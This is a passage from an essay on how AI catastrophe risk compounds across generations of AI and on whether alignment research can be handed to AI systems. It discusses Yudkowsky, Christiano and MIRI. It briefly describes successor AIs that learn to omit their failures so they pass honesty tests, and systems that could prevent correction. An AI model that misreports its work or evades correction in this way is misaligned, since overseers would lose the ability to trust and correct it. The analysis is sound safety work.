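| 1% divided by the generation's number | 96% | 93% | 0% |
| 1%, then half as much each time | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1%, then 5% higher each time | 12% | 0% | 0% |

(In the last row, the risk rises from 1% to 1.05%, then to about 1.10%, and so on.)

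Practical planning doesn't require survival "for ever". In the second row, the chance of survival wouldn't fall to half until after roughly 10^30 generations, which is further ahead than anyone needs to plan. People should care about the sum of the risks over the systems they will actually build, but even that can be large. At four generations a year, 50 generations take only 12.5 years. If five developers each work at that pace and each generation carries an independent 1% risk, the world goes through 250 generations in that time and has about an 8% chance of surviving them all.

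Some losses are partial but permanent. In an interview (Filan, 2021), Christiano said that humanity can't absorb many losses of 20% of its potential. Five such losses in a row would leave about a third of that potential.

If the risk halves with each generation, the first dangerous generation contributes half of the total risk. If that generation carries a 30% risk instead of 1%, people have only about a 51% chance of surviving the whole series, even though the risk falls just as fast. Rapid learning doesn't help much if it starts after a large initial risk, which is close to Yudkowsky's original concern.

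Nobody can measure these probabilities by waiting for failures. Even 50 generations without an irrecoverable failure would be compatible with a risk of about 6% per generation, by the rule of three. People would have to use near misses, tests and improvements in their safeguards to estimate the risk. If failures are growing with capability, as Robinson fears, the world is closer to the table's last row than to its third.

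Routine upkeep probably won't make the risk fall like this, because it applies the same protection to systems that keep getting stronger. Closing a class of failures can help, because it removes that risk from every later generation that uses the same design. Yudkowsky instead wants to end the series of risks, and thinks the first aligned AGI would have to do this through a "pivotal" act that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. Christiano thinks no single act is necessary, since aligned systems could reduce the danger gradually by doing safety research and making the risk clear to everyone.

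### Handing over the work

People could hand later safety research over to one trusted AI system, a middle course between solving alignment completely beforehand and having people repair every generation of AI for ever. The Superalignment project was a bet on this approach. Carlsmith discusses it in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), as part of his wider argument that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on the alignment problem.

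The main reason for using AI systems for safety research is speed. If AI systems are designing their successors, human safety researchers may not be able to keep up without similar help. The first system used for this research would also need only about human ability, so people could still check much of its work. If each generation were better than the last at finding faults in the next, the risk could fall quickly enough to keep the total across generations small. Automated alignment researchers can already repair known failures when they have a good measure of success to aim for.

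MIRI's response to OpenAI questions whether there is a safe point at which to start using AI for alignment research. Nobody knows how capable a system must be to solve alignment or to cause a catastrophe. If solving alignment takes less capability, people have an opportunity to use a system too weak to cause a catastrophe. Otherwise, they would have to trust a dangerous system to do the research that was supposed to tell them whether to trust it. The objection is strongest if alignment needs one brilliant discovery, and weaker if many modest, checkable improvements would be enough, because weaker systems can help with those. OpenAI says it is "not yet proven" that more intelligence can help align superintelligence.

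People would also have to recognise good research. Christiano thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. That is often true, but experts can still miss a subtle error. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before one of them found the flaw, even though nobody had designed it to deceive them.

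Wentworth gives an extreme example in which a medieval lord watches a stranger mix dung, charcoal and sulphur. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them, and letting them argue may not help. He could test the powder, but he would have to follow a procedure he doesn't understand, and the powder might explode. People might be in the lord's position if two AI systems disagreed about whether a new training method was safe.

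An error that people miss could also pass from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose the first AI researcher considers a report honest if every sentence in it is true. It trains its successor to write such reports and tests it by checking each sentence. The successor learns to leave out its failures, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes did, and passes every test. It then trains the next system in the same way. After ten generations, the systems might get perfect test scores and no longer tell the people in charge about anything that goes wrong.

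thezvi worries that people can hope to copy their understanding into AI systems but not to improve it, and that a copy of a copy loses sharpness. This isn't inevitable. Later systems might find mistakes that earlier ones made, just as students sometimes correct their teachers. But they need some evidence that the earlier systems didn't control, such as experiments that people designed or proofs that a simple program can check. Laboratories could also plant known errors in a body of safety research and measure how many each generation finds. This would show whether the process corrects errors of the planted kinds, though not whether it corrects kinds that nobody has thought of.

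Handing safety research over to AI systems changes who does it but may not end it. If the first system needs people to audit it and its successors need new audits, the research continues, with AI systems doing most of it. People could stop only once they had good reason to believe errors were shrinking from one generation to the next.

### What slowing down would change

Many people who accept the first-critical-try argument want developers to slow down. A slower pace reduces the risk only if people use the extra time to make each generation of AI safer. If each generation carries a 1% risk, the chance of surviving 50 generations is about 60%, whether they take 12 years or 50. If people use the extra time to halve the risk per generation to 0.5%, that chance rises to about 78%.

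More time helps with some problems. Harms that take years to appear may show up before the next system arrives. Researchers can find out why one model failed before they train another, and other developers can adopt a good safeguard before they need it. A slowdown also helps if it comes just before systems could prevent people from correcting them, because developers can then study the most capable systems whose failures are still recoverable.

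Extra time helps less with problems that appear only in dangerous systems. Ten more years with weaker systems would give people better theories and tests, but the first dangerous system would still be new. Yudkowsky thinks that having only one critical try would be a terrible challenge by historical standards even with unlimited time to prepare, and that a deadline would be one even with unlimited retries. He expects people to face both limits at once.

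Yudkowsky also argues that an agreement among the leading developers only postpones the deadline, because better chips and algorithms keep making it easier for others to build the same systems. Removing the deadline would require halting progress in both hardware and software worldwide. He wants people to use such a halt to find ways to increase human intelligence before they try again. He doesn't expect researchers to solve AI safety on paper during that time.
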